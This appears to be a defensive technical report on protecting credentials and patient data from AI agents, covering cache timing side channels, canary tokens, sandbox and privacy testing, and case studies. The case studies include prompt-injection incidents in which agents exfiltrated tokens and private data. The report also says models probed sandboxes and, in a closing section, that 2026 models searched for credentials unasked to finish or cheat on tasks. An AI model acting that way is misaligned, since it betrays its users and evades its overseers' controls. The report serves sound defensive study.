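AI providers often keep calculations from recent prompts in a cache. A new prompt that begins with the same text reuses them, so the first token of the response arrives sooner. If customers share a cache, one customer can use this timing difference to test whether another recently sent a particular text.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested whether response times could reveal what another account had sent. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt whose first 95% was the same. Seven of 17 providers, including OpenAI for its embedding model, responded measurably faster to the second prompt than to a new one, even when the two accounts had no connection. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the results.

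A gateway can undo the separation between customers' caches. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, which forwards customers' prompts to many AI companies. Three of these companies kept caches separate when customers contacted them directly, but OpenRouter used its own credentials, so all its customers looked like one account and shared a cache. At Fireworks, the response time revealed another customer's prompt. At Groq, the reply included the number of tokens read from the cache, so an observer didn't need to measure the time. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the tests found a match. The leak disappeared when customers supplied their own keys.

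A credential broker can cause the same problem if the clinic's agents all use one account with an AI provider. The agent that orders supplies may then be able to test what the agent writing psychiatric letters has sent. Separate accounts prevent this but lose some of the savings from caching, since OpenAI discounts cached tokens by 90% for its GPT-5 models.

In both studies, the observer already knew 95% of the text, so neither recovered a real prompt. To recover an unknown prompt, an attacker tries different next words and keeps the one that gets a fast reply, much like the character-by-character attack on a key. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) tests defences against three published attacks of this kind.

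Separate caches are the simplest defence, and *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) lists OpenAI and DeepSeek among the companies that use them. In Yan and Zhang's tests, such isolation increased the typical wait for the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters. Three other designs try to reduce this cost:

- SafeKV separates only text that it classifies as sensitive. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) reports that this reduced the added delay from 50% to 12% on one large model. If the classifier misses a sensitive prompt, that prompt has no protection.
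- KVGov, from Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, lets customers share common instructions and separates their caches where the prompts begin to differ. It keeps an estimated 93% of the cache's benefit, according to a simulation.
- Mirage counts how many different continuations of a sensitive text people try. Once there are too many, it delays replies so that they look uncached. This reduced all three attacks to near chance while keeping the computing savings.

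Mirage leaves the first few guesses unprotected. This is reasonable for a long secret, which takes many guesses to recover, but a few guesses might be enough to find out which of two diagnoses appears in a patient's letter. Separate caches are safer for such records.

### Rate limits

Anyone who shares a limit can learn how much the others have used. Suppose two agents share the clinic's limit of ten refunds a day. If the broker refuses one agent after three refunds, that agent knows the other has made seven. Many services make this easier by stating how many requests remain. In this case that number has 11 possible values, from 0 to 10, so it can reveal 3.5 bits.

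Two agents could also use the limit to communicate. One uses up the day's refunds to signal "yes" or leaves some to signal "no", and the other requests a refund and sees whether it goes through.

The clinic can give each agent its own limit of five, which keeps the total at ten and prevents both problems, but one agent may then have to stop while the other still has refunds to spare. Hiding the number of refunds left helps less, because the eventual refusal still reveals the total.

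### How small leaks add up across sessions

Persistent memory lets an agent get around per-session limits. Suppose a service reveals whether each successive character of the 32-character key is right, but allows only 20 tries per session. An agent that forgets everything between sessions will seldom get past the first character, but one that saves a note such as "first seven characters known, half the options for the eighth tried" can continue where it stopped and finish within 103 sessions. Several agents sharing notes could divide the work and finish sooner.

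The service should therefore count attempts per key, whichever agent or session makes them, though this lets one faulty agent lock out all the others. Replacing the key regularly also helps. With one session a day and a new key every 30 days, the agent gets 600 tries at each key, enough to find about 19 characters. The other 13 still have about 3 × 10²³ possible combinations. Diagnoses can't be replaced, so they need a permanent limit, like a clean room's privacy budget.

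Long answers have a similar problem. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, treat each token that a model writes as a separate release of information about the database it can read. They show that the privacy loss of a whole answer is at most

ε = 2Δ*L*/*T*,

where *L* is the number of tokens, *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and Δ is the most that one person's record can change the score the model gives any possible token. With Δ = 0.1 and *T* = 1, an answer of 200 tokens has a limit of ε = 40, which guarantees almost nothing. Shorter answers and higher temperatures lower the limit but usually make answers less useful. Nothing in an ordinary model guarantees a small Δ, so the formula is better for comparing designs than for certifying one.

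Lahjouji and Colaco found the least protection against leaks that combine several sources or build up across sessions. Information-flow control is the only control they surveyed that covers both. It attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. A note based on a psychiatric record would keep that record's label, so the agent that orders supplies could not open it. But labels spread, so after an agent has read one restricted record, the system may have to restrict everything the agent writes. The labels also don't cover facts inferred from a fast reply or a refusal, unless the software labels those signals too.

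Deleting an agent's notes after each session is simpler and removes leaked information, but the agent also loses useful lessons and has to repeat work. Deletion also doesn't remove information available elsewhere. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-reset questions. If the clinic's patient website uses such questions, an agent could get into an account without guessing the password. The clinic can require another form of identification instead, though patients who forget their passwords may then have to phone or visit.

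## Testing whether the secret is out of reach

If the clinic prints its payment-key setting inside the sandbox and sees a placeholder, it knows only that this setting is clean. The real key could still be in a log or an error message. A fuller test has six steps:

1. List every place where the secret could appear.
2. Put a traceable fake secret in the broker.
3. Confirm that permitted calls work.
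4. Confirm that forbidden destinations receive nothing.
5. Search the files, logs and replies for the fake.
6. Repeat the test after failures, redirects and token renewals.

### Where to look

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company isolates agents that run on its automation service. It warns that a hijacked agent could find secrets in configuration files, SSH keys, logs and `/proc`, where Linux exposes details of running programs. The agent could then publish a secret by encoding it in a comment, so testers should search everything the agent can write as well as these places. GitHub logs network traffic, requests to the model and tool calls at separate points. Testers can use these logs to reconstruct what an agent did, but they should also search them for the secret.

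Cloud machines often have credentials that programs can request from the metadata service at a local address. NVIDIA blocks this address in its software for running OpenClaw agents. Other credential sources still work in that software, including fixed access keys, shared profiles and container credentials, and each needs its own test.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) defines a leak as any exposure to a recipient or channel that a tool's stated purpose does not declare or require. By this definition, a key that a developer accidentally logs has leaked even if no one has misused it.

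### Planting a fake secret

A planted fake is called a honeytoken or canary. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea, which covers fake accounts, files, database records and credentials.

The clinic can store a made-up payment key in the broker and approve its own test server as the destination. The fake key should arrive at that server and appear nowhere else. Because the clinic knows the exact string, it can search for it and for encoded versions of it. The fake key should be about as long as a real one, since Docker's proxy does not insert custom secrets shorter than eight characters.

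The test server should also send the fake back in several forms, including one split across two fields, which Docker's filter can miss.

Fakes can also serve as alarms after the test, if the clinic leaves them where an intruder or a prying agent would find them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of catching a thief who takes one credential at random as

Pr(detect) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β),

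where *k* is the number of fakes, *m* is the number of real credentials within reach, and β is the chance that the alarm misses a stolen fake. With four fakes, one real key and a β of 5%, the chance is 76%. If a broker has kept every real key out of the sandbox, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 95%.

The formula fails if the thief can tell which key is real, for instance because the agent's scripts use only one of them. The fakes must also look like real keys, so the paper's generator learns from real ones which characters tend to follow one another. It uses differential privacy to limit how much the fakes reveal about any one real key.

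### The Corvic experiments

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic's vault from inside the company's own sandbox on 27 September 2026. They ran one experiment with a connection to GitHub and another with one to FRED, the economic data service, and set the expected result of each probe in advance. The vault passed all 16 security probes, which covered seven areas. Five probes checked that it attached credentials only for the approved host, and one checked that an authorised call worked. The other ten covered environment settings, files, unrelated services, cloud metadata, and whether the agent's code could see credentials, with two probes for each.

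The authorised call was the positive control, a check that the system works when it should. The agent's code asked GitHub which account it was using, without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned the account's identity, so the vault must have logged in. Without this check, a sandbox with no network connection would have passed every leak test. A sandbox with no credential would also pass, because it would have nothing to leak. According to Docker's documentation, if nobody has approved a credential, an automated run can start the sandbox without it and print only a warning.

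The negative controls checked that the credential did not go where it shouldn't. Three websites that repeat back whatever they receive returned no credential. OpenAI's service replied that authentication was missing, even while the GitHub connection was active. Without these checks, a vault that sent the GitHub token to every website would have passed.

Kenney and colleagues also searched 20 environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files, and found no secrets. The request the agent's code prepared for GitHub contained no login header, so the vault must have added one later, where the code couldn't see it. Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services timed out after six seconds, so the services were unreachable during the test, but this does not prove that the network always blocks them.

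The FRED call failed safely because the vault was set to put the key in the wrong part of the request. Kenney and colleagues scored this failure separately from the 16 probes, since a broken connection is neither a leak nor evidence of security. But the failure left the FRED experiment without a working positive control. FRED would have returned the same "key not set" reply whether the vault sent the key in the wrong place or did not send it at all. The absence of a FRED key on the other websites is therefore weaker evidence than the absence of the GitHub token.

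The search also needed a control. Kenney and colleagues planted no fake secret and looked for patterns typical of common tokens, so their search could miss a key in an unfamiliar format. Testers can avoid this by planting a fake secret and searching for it, with one copy left in a log on purpose. If the search misses that copy, finding no others is only weak evidence that the secret didn't leak.

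### What 16 passes can support

Suppose the 16 probes were a random sample of all the probes someone might try, and a share *p* of those would expose a failure. The chance that all 16 pass is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This equals 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17.

At 95% confidence, the results are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. Bringing that limit below 1% would require 299 random probes without a failure.

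Even the 17% limit is too generous to the vault, because employees of its maker picked the probes by hand. They may have overlooked the same weaknesses in the test as in the product, and an attacker would look for those weaknesses. Repeating the same 16 probes would add little, since software that follows fixed rules usually gives the same result each time. The passes are good evidence that the vault handled these requests correctly on that day. Kenney and colleagues make a similarly limited claim, and say the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against a system that uses the vault.

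### CapSeal's tests

Jin and colleagues compared their broker, CapSeal, with two systems that gave the agent the secret directly. These two systems serve as a control, which the Corvic study lacks, because a test that can detect leaks should find them in an unprotected system.

| Test | Status | Comparison systems | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a legitimate web or SSH request | Run | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
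| Make the agent reveal a web key | Run | Always leaked | Never leaked |
| Make the agent reveal an SSH key | Run | Never leaked | Never leaked |
| Use a credential outside its limits | Run | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Hide malicious instructions in an MCP tool | Planned as an extension | No result | No result |
| Run commands on remote SSH machines | Left out | No result | No result |

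Where the unprotected systems also passed, the attack may simply have been too weak.

Jin and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.7% for the success rate of attempts to misuse credentials, consistent with about 100 trials and no successes. But the trials repeated fixed scripts, so the interval applies only to those scripts and does not estimate how often a new attack would work. The results also include no attempts to replay an old message or alter the audit log, both of which CapSeal is designed to prevent.

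### Failures, redirects and renewals

A broker that handles ordinary calls safely can still leak the secret in unusual cases, such as a redirect or a token renewal, because different parts of its code handle them. Kenney and colleagues did not test either case.

To test redirects, the clinic can have its approved test server redirect the caller to an unapproved server, which should never receive the fake key. The clinic should also try an unencrypted connection. Docker's proxy forwards such requests without inserting the real key, so the server should receive only the placeholder.

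Renewal is risky because the service sends a new token in its reply, and the broker has to intercept it. Docker normally keeps these tokens out of the sandbox, but the setting `passthrough: true` lets them in, so the clinic should test the exact settings it will use. The test must also run long enough to include a refresh. Docker's proxy keeps a service key fetched from a password manager for 55 minutes by default, so a ten-minute test would miss the refresh.

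To test what happens when something fails, the clinic can enter a wrong key, cut the connection in the middle of a reply and restart the broker. It should search the logs and error messages again after each test.

### Attacking a clean room's privacy claim

A clean room can leak private data through the differences between its answers, so searching for a fake string is not enough to test it. Testers have to try to break the privacy it claims to provide.

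Kifer's *Testing for Differential Privacy Bugs*, a guide published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a test in which the tester creates two datasets that differ by one person, picks a possible result, and shows that it appears more often with one dataset than the claimed ε allows. In his example, a program adds noise to an average age. For a group of one it returns a number, but for an empty group it divides by zero and returns an error. An attacker who knows someone's name could ask for the average age of people with that name and a given birthday, and repeat the query for each possible birthday. The only query that returns a number reveals the person's birthday, and the attack uses almost none of the privacy budget.

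Most leaks are less obvious, so testers run the system many times and measure how well an attack detects whether a person is in the data. Rearranging differential privacy's limit on such attacks gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Suppose a vendor claims ε = 1 and δ = 0. If an attack recognises 10% of the people in the data and wrongly flags 1% of people who are not in it, ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. The claim is false, provided the tester ran the attack often enough to rule out chance.

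A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. According to *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Efficient, End-to-End* (2025), audits of complex systems often produce estimates far from the theoretical limit, so these audits are poor at finding bugs. Kifer adds that, in the worst case, finding every privacy bug is mathematically impossible.

Testers who have the code can do better. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes a tool that runs a program twice, on datasets that differ by one person, and replays the first run's noisy results during the second. If the program takes a different path the second time, private data has influenced a step that should not depend on it. The tool also checks whether one person's record changes the input to each step that adds noise by more than the program assumes.

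The tool found 13 privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. In MOSTLY AI's software, two steps each used the full ε, but the program counted it only once. In Synthcity, certain settings reduced the noise to zero. The researchers stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so others may remain.

Customers of a commercial clean room usually can't inspect its code, but they can attack it using invented patient records. *QueryCheetah* finds such attacks 18 times faster than the previous best automated method, and lets testers vary how much the attacker knows. The test should cover whole sessions, as some of the attacks by Wang and colleagues did. Mao and colleagues call for both a formal privacy guarantee and practical attacks, since each can catch problems the other misses. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) covers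 how to assess the formal guarantee.

### Letting the model probe its own sandbox

Hand-picked probes cover only what the tester thought of, and a capable model may come up with others. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) recommends that outside testers have a model probe its sandbox before they use it. The advice followed incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during security tests. It is meant for organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, but the clinic could adapt it.

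The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses, then tries to escape. The testers tell it to stop and report if it succeeds, and people supervise it closely. The sandbox has no internet access during the exercise and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. If the model escapes, it should reach only the outer sandbox, not someone else's computer.

Anthropic recommends probing at length, because testers may later run the model hundreds or thousands of times. If an escape has a 1 in 1,000 chance in each run, it has a 63% chance of happening at least once in 1,000 runs. Testers should use the model they plan to run, since a weaker one could miss a way out.

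Anthropic also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a configuration error makes the second sentence false, the model may treat the real websites it reaches as simulated.

The clinic could replace its keys with fakes, disconnect the sandbox and ask the agent to find the payment key. *Secret Digger*, a set of instructions from a public GitHub repository, gives an agent a similar job. The agent searches settings, files, running programs and logs, and records what it has tried. At least half of the techniques it uses in each run are new. The clinic should delete such notes before the agent starts real work, because they could help it find a secret later.

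An empty report doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure. The model may have mistaken the instructions for a prompt injection and refused to search, or it may have found a weakness and not reported it. The clinic can hide a fake key in an unusual place to check that the model is searching, and compare the model's report with the logs.

### Evidence to ask for

A buyer or auditor should ask for:

- the version and settings tested, and a list of every place the testers searched
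- proof that permitted calls worked during the leak tests, and that forbidden destinations received no credential
- the results of a search for a planted secret, including a copy left on purpose to test the search
- results after redirects, token renewals, failed logins and restarts
- the same attacks run against an unprotected system, to show that they can succeed
- the number of probes, who chose them, and which planned tests nobody ran
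- for a clean room, the claimed ε, how the budget is counted, and the results of attacks that lasted whole sessions
- the name of the model that probed the sandbox, how long it tried, and whether it found the planted key.

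## Cases where agents exposed secrets by mistake or under outside influence

A system that passes every test can still leak in a way its testers never tried. Seven well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve agents or the software that serves them, and each system had some access control. Four were demonstrations with no known victims. Three of these involved Microsoft 365 Copilot and connectors to GitHub and Supabase, and the fourth was an exercise inside Anthropic. In the other three cases, attackers stole real credentials through the developer tools Nx, Cline and LiteLLM.

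### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also expose private data when nobody is attacking it. Suppose the clinic asks its agent to email an accountant the date and amount of a refund. The tool that looks up the refund returns the patient's whole record, and the agent pastes all of it into the email.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this data over-exposure. In their example, a user asked an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent also sent the card number and security code. They define the over-exposed data as

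(*sent* \ (*needed* ∪ *intended*)) ∩ *read*.

In words, this is everything the agent read and passed on, apart from what the task required and what the user meant to share.

Lin and colleagues built a test environment from 6,675 real tools. Their software wrote prompts that led an agent to read private data with one tool and send something to a third party with another. A panel of language models voted on which of the fields sent were unnecessary for the task. About 57% of the tool sequences exposed more data than the task needed, and 65% of all the fields sent were unnecessary. These figures depend on the models' judgement, and they are not rates for ordinary use because the prompts were designed to trigger such sequences.

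An outbound block would not help the clinic, because the accountant is a legitimate recipient. The clinic needs a narrower tool that returns only the date and amount.

Software that holds credentials can also leak them by accident. LiteLLM (2026) reports that a bug in March, separate from the attack that altered its gateway to AI providers that month, could put keys in its logs in plain text. The bug exposed keys when a customer's own safety filter returned the whole request, including the login headers. Administrators could read the keys in the spending records, as could anyone with access to the customer's monitoring system. The leak was easy to miss because requests kept working normally. LiteLLM lists how long the leak lasted as unknown.

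According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), LiteLLM has seen Claude Code put a user's GitHub token in the body of a response, which a company may then log. This observation comes from an early account of an attack in October, and LiteLLM later corrected parts of that account.

### Instructions hidden in emails, bug reports and support tickets

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot send out any data in its context, without the employee clicking on anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May and Aim Labs published the attack in June under the name EchoLeak.

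*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past Copilot's existing classifier for injected instructions and its filter for removing links. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft said nobody had exploited it against real users, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. A credential broker would not have helped, because Copilot had permission to read the documents and the attack did not need a password. Copilot would have had much less to leak if it had been unable to open internal documents while handling mail from strangers.

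Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a similar attack on the official connector between agents and GitHub. The researchers used an account with one public repository and several private ones. They filed an issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone can post on a public repository, and put instructions for an agent in it. They then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the open issues. Claude followed the instructions, read the private repositories and put what it found in a proposed change to the public repository. The leak included the demonstration user's salary and plans to move to South America.

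By default, the desktop app asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A confirmation can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports that Claude Code could run commands from a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading those settings.

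The GitHub connector worked as designed. Hiding its token from Claude would have made no difference, because the token gave access to the private repositories as well as the public one. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. It sells software that enforces such rules, but a GitHub token limited to one repository would have a similar effect.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its hosted connector, and it now blocks requests that contain a recognisable credential. The scan would not have caught the salary leaked in the demonstration, because a salary does not look like a credential. GitHub acknowledges that the scan does not stop leaks of other data.

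In July 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how a customer could use a support ticket to steal credentials from a database provided by Supabase, a service for app developers. Willison (2025) quotes their account. The customer writes instructions in the ticket. When a developer later has the coding agent Cursor read the tickets, the agent copies a private table of access tokens into the ticket's thread, where the customer can see it.

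The database had row-level security, which limits the rows that each user can read. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) maintains that this protection stayed in force but acknowledges that the connector had higher privileges in the demonstration. The agent was therefore a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. It could read the token table, which the customer could not, and write to places the customer could read.

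Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through the connector. The connector offers a read-only mode, a setting that limits it to one project, and switches for groups of tools. Read-only mode would have kept the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, although Supabase warns that injection remains the main danger even in that mode. The company also wrapped query results in warnings not to follow instructions inside them and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data, the live data of a working service.

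Willison attributes such leaks to a combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. He points out that the GitHub and Supabase connectors can each provide all three, so a developer can create the danger by installing just one of them.

### The prompt an employee pasted

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee copied a malicious prompt from an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request and pasted it into Claude Code. The agent therefore received the instructions from its own user.

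Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt. That prompt's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. The result does not measure how often other prompts would work.

The controls in place were Claude's training and Anthropic's classifiers, which both rely heavily on what the user wants. The user had supplied the instructions, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack, namely blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but blocks network access by default, so it would have blocked the outgoing request.

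The exercise almost created another risk. Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in Slack, its internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a canary string to alert them if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What training can and cannot do

Claude resists instructions from outsiders much better than it resisted that prompt. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts.

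If each of the 100 attempts had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one would succeed with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The measured rate is lower, perhaps because every attempt fails on some of the benchmark's tasks, or perhaps because the 0.1% is rounded. Either way, repeated attempts raise the attacker's chances more than fiftyfold. An attacker who instead sent one such message to each of 10,000 clinics with the same agent would expect to succeed at about ten of them.

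These rates are low enough to make training worthwhile, but too high for training to be the only protection for a payment key. The rates also leave out cases like the pasted prompt, where the model has good reason to trust the source. Anthropic explains that training affects what an agent tends to do, while limits on its environment determine what it can do. Separate detectors can also fail. Copilot's classifier missed EchoLeak, and Invariant Labs found that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its attack on GitHub users.

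### Nx and the agents already on developers' computers

Nx is a tool for building and testing software. On 26 August 2025, attackers began publishing altered versions of it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reports that a script in these versions prompted AI coding tools on the developer's computer, such as those running Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, to search for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, settings files and cryptocurrency wallets. The script then uploaded the results to a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account.

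The eight altered versions were available for five hours and 20 minutes. StepSecurity, which analysed the attack, estimated that it might have affected thousands of developers. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public and copy them into other accounts. GitHub's access controls did not prevent this because the tokens were valid.

The script already ran on the developer's computer, so it could probably have searched many of the same files without an agent. With agents, the attackers didn't have to program a search for each kind of secret. A broker on the same computer would have given limited protection, since malware running outside the agent's sandbox might have reached the broker's store of keys.

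### Cline's issue-sorting agent

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues and allowed it to run commands. Any GitHub user could open an issue containing text that Claude would read. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, explains that Claude's job ran in a temporary environment that could read Cline's code but not change it. A separate nightly job held the tokens for publishing new versions. But the two jobs shared a cache, so an attacker who controlled Claude's job could plant files there that the nightly job would run.

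In *Clinejection*, Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, identified three publishing tokens that an attacker could steal this way. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the vulnerable jobs and begun replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong npm token, so the exposed one stayed valid.

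On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Rizwan reports that the package contained no malicious code and that nobody took user data.

Cline has confirmed the flaw and the misuse of the token, but it is less certain that the attacker used the flaw to get the token. The blog post that LWN summarises treats it as fact that the attacker got the token through an injected prompt. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection.

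Cline has removed the agent and no longer uses caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It has also stopped using a permanent npm token. GitHub now confirms the identity of each release job when it publishes, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Rizwan compares the old arrangement to letting every GitHub user run commands on Cline's systems.

### The two LiteLLM thefts

LiteLLM suffered two attacks in 2026. The March attack did not depend on an agent's behaviour, so a security executive quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* distinguishes it from prompt injection. The attack matters because LiteLLM often runs beside the keys that agents use.

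On 24 March, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these versions stole credentials and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when building its software. Customers who used the official Docker image were safe because it specified an exact earlier version of each component.

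Estimates of the damage measure different things. Hartman's figure of 500,000 corporate identities covers the wider campaign. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, also gives a figure of 434,000 software pipelines. A company named in the archive did not necessarily lose money or data.

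After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its release process and added stronger checks. Attackers still published another altered version on 21 October, this time after stealing a credential meant for an agent. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the company's investigation. LiteLLM's experimental platform for running agents needed a GitHub token to propose code changes. It held a token belonging to the organisation's owner, with full access to every repository, instead of a restricted one.

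In May, someone at LiteLLM published the platform's master key by mistake. The team noticed and marked it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to reach the platform and extract the owner's token. The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a particular device, but it had relaxed that rule earlier the same week.

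The altered version received about 49,000 downloads in under two hours. It collected credentials whenever Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM, and searched LiteLLM's database for AI provider keys. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. LiteLLM has since started revoking every token associated with its internal systems and no longer keeps a permanent key for signing releases.

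### Which control would have helped

The table compares four controls, with a separate row for each LiteLLM attack. The answers are judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody appears to have rerun these attacks with the missing control in place.

| Case | Credential broker | Narrower scope | Clean room | Outbound block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration) | No. The data at risk was in documents | Yes, if Copilot could not open internal files while handling outside mail | No. Copilot needs the documents' text | Only if it covered every address Copilot's answers could reach |
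| GitHub connector (demonstration) | No. Claude did not need to see the token | Yes. Access to one repository would have been enough | No. The agent has to read code and issues | No. The data left through GitHub |
| Supabase connector (demonstration) | Partly. A broker could have kept the tokens out of the database | Yes. The agent did not need the token table | Partly. It would have withheld the tokens, but also the tickets' text | No. The data left through the database |
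| Pasted prompt (exercise) | Yes, if the file held only placeholders | Partly. Weaker credentials would have limited the harm | Not relevant | Yes |
| Nx (real theft) | Partly, if the keys were on another machine | Partly. Weaker tokens might have kept private repositories private | Not relevant | No. The data left through GitHub |
| Cline (real theft) | Partly. It would have hidden the token, but an attacker could still have published through it | Yes. The agent did not need to run commands or share a cache | Not relevant | Partly. It might have kept the token in, but not prevented its use |
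| LiteLLM, March (real theft) | Partly, if the keys were on another machine | Partly. Weaker keys would have limited the harm | Not relevant | Yes, if it allowed only known addresses |
| LiteLLM, October (real theft) | Partly. The master key could still have let the attacker act through it | Yes. The agents only needed to propose changes | Not relevant | Doubtful. The attacker reached the platform from outside |

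Narrower scope is the most consistently useful control in these cases. The agents at Cline and LiteLLM and in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations had far more access than their jobs required. A broker would have fully prevented only the leak of the cloud credentials, where the attacker wanted a copy of a key. In most of the other cases, the attacker either wanted something besides a credential or could have caused harm through the broker.

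Blocking outbound traffic would not have stopped leaks through services needed for normal work, as in the GitHub and Supabase cases here and the Claude Cowork case.

The clean room performs poorly in the table because these agents had to read emails, code or tickets in full. It would suit the clinic's agent far better, since that agent needs only totals to answer managers' questions. None of the four controls would have kept people from installing the altered LiteLLM packages, but specifying an exact earlier version of each component, as the Docker image did in March, would have prevented it.

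### What the published cases leave out

These cases don't show how often agents leak secrets, because many leaks leave no obvious trace. Anthropic points out that when injected text makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The three thefts were discovered in developer software that anyone could download and inspect. If the clinic's agent put one patient's diagnosis in a letter to another patient, perhaps only the recipient would notice.

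The people who publish such cases also have their own interests. Invariant Labs sells a scanner for the kind of attack it demonstrated. Microsoft and Supabase have reason to emphasise that they know of no victims, and each can report only leaks that it detected or heard about from customers.

Accounts may also fail to distinguish demonstrations from actual losses. Mireshghallah and Li call the Supabase demonstration a "leak incident", although Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data. Early explanations can also be wrong. LiteLLM first believed that its October attacker had taken GitHub tokens from logs, then traced the theft to the agent platform.

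Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that only 2.0% dealt with leaks through agents. Nearly half dealt with models memorising their training data.

Failed attacks are even harder to find in public records. A company has little reason to announce that its block on outbound traffic stopped a leak, so published cases mostly involve controls that failed or were missing. We can't tell from these cases which control stops the most attacks, though they can prove that secrets can leak by a particular route.

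## When the model itself is looking for the secret

An agent may look for a secret without any outsider telling it to. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI looked for credentials that nobody had asked them to find, and used some of them to break into other organisations' systems. In almost every case, the model seems to have been trying to finish a task or cheat on it.

### How this differs from an injection

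| | Injected agent | Self-directed model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the goal | An outsider's hidden text | Usually the assigned task, when the permitted route fails |
| Success | The outsider gets the secret or the action they want | The model can use the secret, wherever it is |
| Knowledge of the system | Mostly what the outsider guessed beforehand | Whatever the model learns from hours of probing |
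| Testing | Testers can plant the same text | The model may suspect a test and behave better |
| Copies of the model | Each has to read the injected text | All may have the same reason to search, and can share results |

Filtering patients' emails can stop a prompt injection, but it doesn't help when the clinic's own task gives the agent a reason to look for a key. The agent also has time to study the broker by sending it unusual requests and noting which ones fail.

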